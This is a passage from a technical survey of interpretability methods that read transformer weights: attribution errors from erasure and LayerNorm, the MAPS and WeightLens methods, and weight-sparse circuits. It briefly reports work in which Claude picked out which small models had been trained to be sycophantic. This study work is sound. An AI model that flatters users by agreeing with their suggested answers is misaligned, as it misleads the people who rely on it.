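Erasing heads have attribution scores opposite in sign to those of the head they erase. Janiak and colleagues took the model's two top predictions at every position of 30 samples and attributed the difference between their logits. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depends on head 0.2. These scores had a correlation of −0.70 with head 0.2's own, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution on average. This is less than the 90.7% figure, which measures erasure along the direction of the head's own output rather than the direction that separates two particular tokens.

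### Prompts on which attribution misleads

The output of head 0.2 happens to align with the unembedding vectors of a few tokens. Janiak and colleagues picked four of these and wrote prompts for which each was the correct prediction:

| Prompt | Top prediction and runner-up | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom", then "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", then "University" | 1.89 |
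| The start of a method in a Python class | Two underscores, then "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", then "church" | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, attribution gives head 0.2 a significant share of the lead. Replacing the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts left its scores unchanged, so the head seems to favour "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. The same replacement drastically changed the scores of the heads that scored highest on each prompt.

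This test shows that head 0.2 doesn't use the prompt to choose the word. Concluding that the head has no effect also requires the erasure measurements, since a constant push toward "bottom" would still matter if it reached the output. Erasure may even be possible because the head's output doesn't depend on the text. An attention head reads from the positions it attends to, so it can cancel a vector at its own position only if those positions hold a similar one.

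Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one model, so their results don't show how common such erasure is elsewhere. They advise testing attribution on prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious contributions average out. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's output during a run and allows the computations in later layers to change in response.

### Looking for erasure in larger models

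McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, and the direct effect was usually larger. When they removed an attention layer that promoted the top token, later MLPs that normally lowered that token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, this weaker suppression and self-repair by other attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers call these MLPs erasing, but the MLPs may respond to the prediction itself, whichever component made it, which would be closer to copy suppression than to erasing one head's output.

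Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, searched for erasure in the weights alone. A neuron whose output vector points opposite to its input vector removes the direction it detects. In all 12 models they examined, which had up to 9 billion parameters, the median cosine between the two vectors was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Neurons in these models also have a second input vector, the gate. When the gate's value is slightly negative, the neuron strengthens the direction instead. The weights therefore show a tendency, but not what a neuron does on a particular input.

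Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. The cosines were mostly positive in the earliest layers, tended to be negative in the rest of the first half, and tended to be positive in the second half. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) treats this change from negative to positive as one measure of how much of its depth a model uses.

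Gerstner and Schütze found removal mainly in late layers, which appears to conflict with the result from Csordás and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Gerstner and Schütze compare the weights within a neuron, while Csordás and colleagues compare everything a layer writes, including its attention output, with everything already in the residual stream. Neither comparison shows which component's output is removed. Csordás and colleagues also caution that superposition may undermine their interpretation, and that the cosine misses new features that a layer writes while erasing old ones.

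*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the projection ratio. Oskin added vectors to the residual stream of a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, and one added in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. Because Oskin added these vectors, the results show that early additions tend to be mostly lost by the output, but not that the model routinely erases its own heads' direct effects.

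A direct path can also be redundant without any erasure. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines small two-layer transformers that sort sequences. Once the first MLP had read the first attention layer's output, the researchers could subtract that output from the stream without losing information needed for the answer. The attention layer contributes to the answer through the MLP rather than through its direct path.

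*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes projections onto the vocabulary as illusory for components that act mainly through later ones, and criticizes many studies for justifying such projections only by how plausible the results look. If a component acts through a later head's values, the analyst should multiply its output by that head's OV matrix before applying the unembedding. If it changes where the later head attends, the relevant product is in the QK circuit, and a list of promoted tokens explains little.

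### The scale of the final LayerNorm

Even when no later layer interferes, a fixed matrix gives only the direction of a head's direct effect, meaning which tokens rise relative to others. The size of the effect also depends on $s$, and therefore on the entire input.

Removing a component also changes $s$. Suppose the component supplies 4 of a token's total of 20 before division by $s$, and $s=10$. The logit is then 2, and the component's attribution is 0.4. Removing the component lowers the total to 16. If $s$ falls to 8, the logit stays at 2, so the removal has no effect on it. If $s$ falls to 6.4, the logit rises to 2.5, so the attribution has the wrong sign.

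McGrath and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by holding $s$ fixed when they compute the direct effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, let $s$ change and measured the difference for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 texts. On average, attribution was off by 49% of the typical size of the direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that rescaling alone makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, although this average counts negative values as zero.

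Oskin found that in the original GPT-2, the ratio of the actual to the predicted drop in the target logit could be negative. He therefore measures the target's lead over its strongest competitor. A change in $s$ multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor, apart from LayerNorm's constant term, so it can change the size of this lead but not its sign.

### Folding and removing LayerNorm

Merging LayerNorm's other steps into the next matrix is called folding. Let $P$ be the matrix that subtracts a vector's average from each of its entries, $\Gamma$ the diagonal matrix of learned factors, and $\beta$ the vector of learned constants. Then

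$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac1s\,(W_U\Gamma P)\,x+W_U\beta.$$

Replacing the originals with $W_U\Gamma P$ and $W_U\beta$ leaves the model's output unchanged. Also replacing $s$ with a constant would make the whole step linear, but would change the model.

In GPT-2, $s$ varies little except at the first token and at markers that separate documents. Even so, Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, found that freezing $s$ at a constant in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 small at once damaged the model beyond repair. Freezing it gradually, with training in between, worked after about 500 million tokens, or two hours on one graphics processor. The resulting model's loss on web text was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that kept LayerNorm and had the same extra training. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim roughly equates a gap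 of that size with shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured these losses on a version of the Pile without the tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data:

| Model | Original | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
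| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 but a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The average was so high because the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

In GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, attribution measures a head's direct effect with 0% error. An OV table then gives the head's actual contributions to the logits if we know its attention weights and input, and attention scores no longer have a separate unknown factor for each key. Softmax and the MLPs are still nonlinear, and attribution still leaves out erasure by later layers. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. Removing LayerNorm didn't make it more accurate,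 so other nonlinear steps probably cause most of its error.

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) applies the same conversion to small attention-only models that fill in masked tokens. The conversion allows an induction head's attention score to be split into additive terms, one for each pair of earlier components. In the two-layer models, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, barely changed, from 117.5 to 117.2, but the benefit from a repeated sequence fell from 4.13 to 3.67 nats.

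An exact reading of a converted model may thus be wrong about the original. Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium became more confident without LayerNorm. Certain neurons in its last MLP normally regulate confidence by changing $s$, but they have no effect in the converted model.

### When attribution is good enough

Attribution is popular because one run of the model gives a score for every component, while ablation needs a separate run for each. The two methods often agree. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared them for individual heads on its own reasoning prompts and found a strong correlation.

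The evidence from *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) is more mixed. The paper uses direct paths to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text, in models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 families. Removing the highest-scoring heads sharply reduced retrieval but left the models' recall of learned facts intact. Patching individual heads in two of the models also identified heads mostly in the upper layers, but its top ten shared only two heads with the direct-path top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

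In Gemma-3-12B, attribution also selected several first-layer heads that patching did not. The paper leaves open whether later layers cancel the output of these heads, as in GELU-4L, or other heads make up for the loss of any one of them. A linear correction learned from data can account for some of what later layers do, but not for heads whose output favours the answer only after an MLP has transformed it.

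Adding up attribution scores can also overestimate the effect of removing components. In Oskin's model, removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest attributions lowered the target logit by only 42% to 50% of the predicted amount. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, although erasure would also produce a shortfall. The ranking was still useful, since removing the top components changed the prediction far more often than removing the same number at random.

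The condition for trusting a single score is simple to state. Let $R$ be everything that changes in response to removing component $c$, including the outputs of later layers and the scale $s$. The logit then drops by

$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c)+R.$$

In the example of heads A and B, $R=-2.7$, so the score of 3 is ten times too large but has the right sign. Attribution always has the right sign if $|R|$ is smaller than the score. Agreement with ablation on a set of prompts is evidence that this condition holds, but doesn't prove it.

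With $s$ held fixed, $R$ is zero if no later component reads the output. In a standard transformer, only the last MLP meets this condition, because the last layer's attention heads feed into it. The last layer's heads also meet it in attention-only models and in models such as Pythia, which compute each layer's attention and MLP from the same input. If $s$ can change, the size of the score is no longer reliable even for these components. But subtracting the component's contribution from one token's lead over another still shows which token will be ahead once the component is removed, provided the final normalisation has no constant term.

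## Predicting the function of heads and features from parameters in larger models

Researchers checked the readings of head 10.7 and head 0.2 with experiments designed for each head. Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads, and a transcoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B can have about 16,000 features in each layer. With so many components, we can treat weight readings statistically and count how many of the heads or features that appear from their weights to have some function have it when the model runs.

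### Scoring every head for twenty relations

Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva address this for attention heads in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, with a method they call MAPS. For each head they compute

$$M=W_U\,W_OW_V\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

the same kind of token-to-token table that McDougall and colleagues used for head 10.7, with one column for each attended token $s$. For the largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, the raw embedding gave better results than the effective embedding, so they used that instead.

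They then check the table against lists of token pairs. The list for "country to capital", for example, contains France with Paris and Egypt with Cairo. If $D_R$ is the list for relation $R$, the head's relation score is

$$\phi_R(M)=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf 1\bigl[t\text{ is among the }k\text{ highest entries of column }s\bigr].$$

For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. The 20 relations cover factual knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations such as finding a word's first letter. Reversing the signs in the table gives a score for suppressing the target instead of promoting it.

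A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. To check that this threshold isn't too low, Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones that had the same mean and spread. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached it. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

### Comparing the scores with running heads

To measure what the heads actually do, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England". They projected each head's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and computed the same score from this output. They did this once with the head attending only to the last token and once with its normal attention. These are the correlations across heads between the score from the weights and the score at run time:

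| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, last token only | Llama-3.1 8B, normal attention | Pythia 12B, last token only | Pythia 12B, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

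Even with attention restricted, the head's input is a real residual stream, which includes whatever earlier layers have written. The high correlations in those columns therefore show that the output tables usually still predict the head's output when the input is real rather than idealised. The columns for normal attention also depend on where the head attends, which MAPS isn't designed to predict.

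Some correlations are low because hardly any head has the function. For "work to location", which pairs, for example, a chef with a kitchen, the correlation in Llama-3.1 8B is about 0.45, and no head in that model scores above 0.10.

A head can write the names of capital cities without the model using them to answer a question, so Elhelo and Geva also removed the highest-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero at the last token of prompts such as "The capital of France is". In Pythia 12B, removing 75 of these heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00, while accuracy on other relations stayed at about 0.90. Removing random heads lowered accuracy on capitals only to 0.95. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 19 of the highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22.

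The method did not find the necessary heads for every relation. When the researchers removed the heads for translating English into Spanish from Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 0.94 to 0.97. Removing the heads for "noun to pronoun" left accuracy on that task at 0.98. Other parts of the model may do these tasks, or may take over when the heads are gone.

### From many heads to one

A high correlation across heads does not guarantee that the reading of any particular head is right. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and, for simplicity, every score is either 0 or 1. The tables predict that 20 heads copy names. At run time, 18 of those 20 do, and none of the other 980 does. The correlation is

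$$\frac{18\cdot980}{\sqrt{20\cdot980\cdot18\cdot982}}\approx0.95,$$

the same as for name copying in Llama-3.1 8B, yet one in ten of the heads labelled as name copiers doesn't copy names at all.

The labels are also loose. The Llama list for capitals has 45 countries, and a head is labeled as implementing the relation if the right capital is among its top 25 tokens for as few as seven of them. Even for the best head in Llama-3.1 8B, this is true of only about half the countries. A reader who knows only that a head "implements" the relation therefore can't predict what it will write for a particular country, such as Bulgaria.

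The removal experiments have a similar limit because they test heads as a group. The experiment on Pythia 12B removed 75 heads, though only 31 heads in the model pass the threshold for capitals, and it doesn't show which of the 75 the model needed.

A head may also have the predicted function but play no part in the task under study. In GPT-2 small, MAPS labels 21 heads as name copiers in addition to the three name movers from the study of indirect object identification. That study classed six of the 21 as backups and did not identify the other 15 as name movers. For those 15, the score from the weights correlated at 0.94 with the score at run time, so the tables seem to be right about what these heads write. MAPS also missed two backup heads that the earlier study had found by experiment.

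### Describing features from their weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues attempted the same for transcoder features in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their method, WeightLens, finds tokens whose embeddings align unusually well with a feature's encoder vector. It also finds earlier features whose decoder vectors align unusually well with that encoder vector, and adds the tokens from their descriptions. It works from the first layer to the last, so each description can build on earlier ones. The run-time check described earlier drops candidate tokens that fail to activate the feature. This is meant to keep mistakes in early layers from spreading to later ones.

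At least one candidate token survived for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers compared the resulting descriptions with ones that a language model wrote after reading texts that strongly activated the feature. Another language model helped grade both sets. A description has high clarity if texts written to fit it activate the feature, and high purity if the feature activates mainly on texts that fit it.

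| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Clarity, from weights | Clarity, from activations | Purity, from weights | Purity, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Descriptions from weights have higher clarity because they list tokens that reliably activate the feature, but lower purity because they miss other inputs that activate it. Neither kind of description predicted well how the model's output would change when the researchers strengthened or removed a feature.

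One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows that a token table can fail completely. The feature fires on variants of the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The feature also has an extremely strong connection from a feature in layer 18, whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL".

The researchers traced the layer-20 feature's activation on the prompt "The team completed all" to see which inputs mattered in practice. The embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 and the layer-18 feature 8.03. The embedding's figure includes routes through attention heads, which the direct table leaves out. The embedding contributed 60.67 to the layer-18 feature, and the next-largest source contributed 8.39. A token table is a good guide to the layer-18 feature because the token supplies most of its input directly.

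### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, read connections between visual concepts from three of them: CLIP, which learned to match images with text; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and a ViT trained on labelled photographs. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. If $d_s^{\,l}$ is what feature $s$ writes to layer $l$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of a later feature $t$, the weight between them is

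$$w_{s\to t}=\Bigl(\sum_l d_s^{\,l}\Bigr)\cdot e_t,$$

where the sum covers the layers between the two features. Many large weights connect features that are rarely active together, as with the interference weights in the one-layer language model. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active on the same input.

To test the result, they replaced the ten most strongly connected upstream features for each of 50 classes of photographs with their average values. A larger drop in accuracy means the model was relying more on those features.

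| Model | Intact | Random features | Raw weights | Co-activation alone | Weights times co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Raw weights were better than chance at picking out important features in all three models, but combining them with co-activation worked much better. Like ERA and TWERA, this combination depends on data. Choosing where to start also requires images, because the circuit for a class begins from the last-layer features that photographs of that class activate most.

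Chen and colleagues also use the weights to look for shortcuts, which are features that a model relies on to identify a class although they seldom appear with it. They search for large weights to a class from features that are rarely active on its images. In the ViT, they found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both known from earlier research. But interference weights look much the same, so each candidate still needs an experiment to show that the model uses it.

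### Language models that read raw weights

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could look at the weights of small networks, printed as text, and work out what the networks did. It could also repair networks and write new ones. Two studies from November 2026 tested such claims with Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu, whose results on copying heads and training languages came up at the start, repeated the whole set of tasks with grading rules fixed in advance. These are the other reading tasks, none of which allowed Claude to run the network:

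| Task | Correct answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Name the Atari game a network plays | 14 of 20 | Never recognised Ms. Pac-Man |
| Name a simple control task (two versions) | 7 of 20 and 6 of 20 | Guessed from the number of inputs and outputs |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 9 of 15 | Took circles for handwritten digits |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two language models | 6 of 6 | Named heads that failed a follow-up test |

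Claude also correctly identified all ten untrained networks that Kundu included as controls.

The Atari networks take the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. Claude correctly found the bytes with the largest weights, then matched them to memory maps it recalled for Pong and Breakout. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but did not recall a map that fitted them.

In the control tasks, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that a network's shape wouldn't reveal its task. But the padded shapes matched those of other well-known benchmarks, and Claude named those benchmarks in 47 of 56 runs. In the second version, Claude was right in all seven answers that mentioned padding or unused inputs, and wrong in all 21 that didn't.

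The sycophancy result is the most relevant to safety. Kundu trained three pairs of small Gemma models, and one model in each pair learned to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. Claude multiplied out each head's OV circuit and picked the model whose late heads copied answer labels more strongly. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts at a similar task. Claude's six correct answers are weaker evidence than they appear because they come from only three pairs.

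The heads that Claude named did not attend to the user's suggestion strongly enough to pass Kundu's test. This leaves the claim about location unconfirmed, but it doesn't refute the reading, which was about what the heads write. When Claude could also see attention patterns, it named heads that passed in all six runs.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude had no calculator or other tools, but it was good at local arithmetic. For example, it worked out from stored averages that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that their output weights separate vehicles from animals.

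To find out where the class names came from, Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs. Claude found the group in its new place but named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, so all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. When given a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Claude concluded with 70% confidence that the images showed animals. It correctly linked a green feature to the output for trees, but called that output "frog".

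Claude also drew conclusions from too few weights. In a network trained on images of cats and dogs, it checked 10 of 78 hidden units and inferred that the evidence was strongest at the top of the image, where it expected heads and ears. Across all 78 units, the evidence was strongest in the second row. Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, and it may be infeasible for any reader to follow every weight by hand without tools.

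Editing a network can succeed without much understanding of the original. Kundu gave Claude a network that never got its car up a hill, and Claude's best edit, which it could not test, raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. For a network whose lunar lander only hovered, the best edit raised the success rate from 0% to 85.6%. Claude diagnosed both failures correctly, but nearly all its edits switched off the learned units and installed a standard controller from memory.

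The largest edit was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. Claude raised its score on a set of maths problems from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%, but had results from practice runs to guide it. Every edit acted at the output layer. Rescaling the final normalisation, which makes the model's choice of words more random, alone raised the score to between 21% and 22%. A similar attempt on a model that rarely loops brought no improvement, so the edit seems to have reduced the repetition rather than added mathematical ability.

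### What predicts a correct reading

Depth affects readings of inputs and outputs differently. Tables that compare a feature's encoder with the input vocabulary work well in early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the token embeddings. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the share of features with a validated description falls in the middle layers and partly recovers in later ones. Many of the late features respond to one word and predict its usual continuation, such as "for" after "apologize". GPT-2 small has no such dip, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues think its simpler treatment of position may be the reason.

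Tables that end in the output vocabulary work best in middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva gave the language model GPT-4o the strongest token pairs of every head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. It found a pattern in 60% to 96% of the heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% of the heads in the early and last layers. When people checked its answers, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases. An early head whose table has no visible pattern may still be active, because it may write information for later layers that no list of output tokens can express.

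Dependence on context makes weights harder to interpret at any depth. In Pythia 12B, the readings of name-copying heads became much less accurate with normal attention, while those for capitals hardly changed. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has few features that single tokens activate reliably, and most of the others respond to very specific contexts. Activation-based descriptions also do poorly on features that weight-based descriptions fail to capture, so the difficulty comes partly from the features themselves.

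MAPS builds its tables from single tokens, but the correlation was usually about as strong when Elhelo and Geva repeated their comparison with words that the tokenizer splits into several. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, it was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower, and the largest drop was 0.13. This is presumably because earlier layers combine the pieces into one vector that resembles a single token's.

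Readings are less reliable when a feature responds to a combination of tokens that no single token can represent. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B fires on Python code that draws graphs, and has a strong, seemingly meaningful connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots". The word "plots" alone doesn't activate the later feature, so the validation step discards it and keeps "receptor", which does. The final description therefore leaves out the feature's response to code.

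## Transformers and layers built so that their weights can be read

The readings so far were of trained networks taken as given. Certified training instead pushes a network towards weights that are easy to bound, and removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 made direct effects exact. Some researchers go further and design whole networks or single layers so that people can read the weights.

### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

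Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero. They kept a shrinking share of the weights over the first half of training, until about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models and each neuron had only a few connections. The online comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the main advantage is certainty that the connections are sparse and include no interference weights.

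To find the part of a model that performs a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a single or a double quote closes a string. They then trained a program to find the smallest set of nodes that still performs each task well when every other node is fixed at its average over the training data. A node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact made the model much worse at the task.

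The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head moves that information to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections in the whole network, including those 9, so Gao and colleagues think someone could understand the circuit without examples of the task.

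At a fixed size, removing more weights from a model makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still puts the limit for keeping them interpretable at tens of millions of nonzero weights.

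### Predicting errors from the bracket circuit

In another task, the model has to end a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". Gao and colleagues worked out the circuit by hand in about a day:

1. The embedding of "[" writes to three coordinates of the residual stream.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these into one entry of its value vector, which is large at every "[". The head's queries are nearly zero, so it attends almost equally to all earlier tokens and outputs the average of this entry. The average serves as a measure of nesting depth.
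3. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a fixed extra term in the softmax denominator that takes up nearly all the attention when scores are low. Only a high average overcomes the sink, and the head then promotes "]]".

The circuit uses the average as a substitute for counting, and the two can come apart. Suppose "[" contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the model predicts "]]" when the average exceeds 0.07. These numbers are invented, but they show both errors that follow from the circuit:

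| Text before the closing bracket | "[" tokens | All tokens | Average | Model predicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
| Comment with a stray "[", then a flat list | 2 | 24 | 0.08 | ]] | ] |
| Nested list with a long inner row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with "]]". Making a nested list very long made the unpruned model close it with "]", and the error varied with the strength of the averaged signal. Long lists also caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had analyzed. Gao and colleagues demonstrate the comment attack with an example and plot the effect of list length, but they report no success rate for either, so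 the evidence supports their prediction of the kind of error but not a claim about how often it happens.

The prediction also isn't strictly sound. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out further components with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues treated a layer-3 head that amplifies the depth signal as redundant. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of the layer-2 signal raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 for deleting it, so the simplification is good but not exact. Gao and colleagues also think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

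### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the circuits often worked differently from the models they came from.

In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when mia was at the park" with "he" or "she". Drori changed the target to a nonsensical one, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The pruning program still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. Since the model never learned the nonsensical task, pruning may also produce circuits the model doesn't use when it is applied to tasks the model did learn.

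Pruning also changed what individual parts did. In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to everything and still got the right answer, because its only remaining value entries responded to names. Another change was in a node that was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names after pruning.

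The most direct test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a model could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The original model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and many of the resulting circuits followed only that rule. Even a correct reading of such a circuit's weights would therefore give wrong predictions about the original model.

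Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. One suspected cause is the normalisation step, which scales up the output of the few remaining nodes. Holding the scale at its original value gave much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model and worse in another. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. A commenter on the post reported that averages usually gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their test falls short of the strictest standard of faithfulness. Drori's objection does not apply to their long-list attack, because they ran it on the unpruned model.

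Another reply proposes a stricter test, in which the analyst chooses which nodes to keep and an adversary then searches for the combination of other nodes whose removal does the most harm. Pruning succeeds if a single pattern of removals gives the right answer, which can happen because the removed parts cancel. The adversary would look for a pattern in which the removed parts don't cancel. This resembles the pessimal ablation in the proofs for maximum-finding models, except that the adversary's search may miss the worst case.

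Pruning a model after training may not help in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained vision transformers, retrained them to recover accuracy, and compared their circuits with the dense model's. Zhang limited the normalisation effect and compared only circuits that matched their own models equally well. The dense model's circuits had 15.0% of all nodes on average, and the main pruned models' circuits had 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The pruned models' circuits contained fewer weights, but only because those models had fewer weights throughout.

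Another design limits how many neurons are active at once, instead of how many connections the model has. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) let only eight neurons per MLP fire at a time in a language model of children's stories. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction.

### Descriptions of single weights

Testing one weight in the intact model avoids the problem of pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model read the most affected passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions that might describe them, such as one that checks whether the current token is *import* or *from*.

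To score a function $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ holds, then

$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

They compute the same quantity for the opposite condition, "not $f$", and the score is

$$\min\bigl(\text{recovery}(f),\;1-\text{recovery}(\text{not }f)\bigr).$$

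Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where $f$ is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, and restoring it only where $f$ is false leaves an increase of 0.0009, both terms and the score are 0.9. A weight passes if the score is at least 0.75 and $f$ is true at no more than half of all positions. A function that picks positions at random would score about 0.5 at best.

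They then scored the chosen function on text that the language model had not seen:

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

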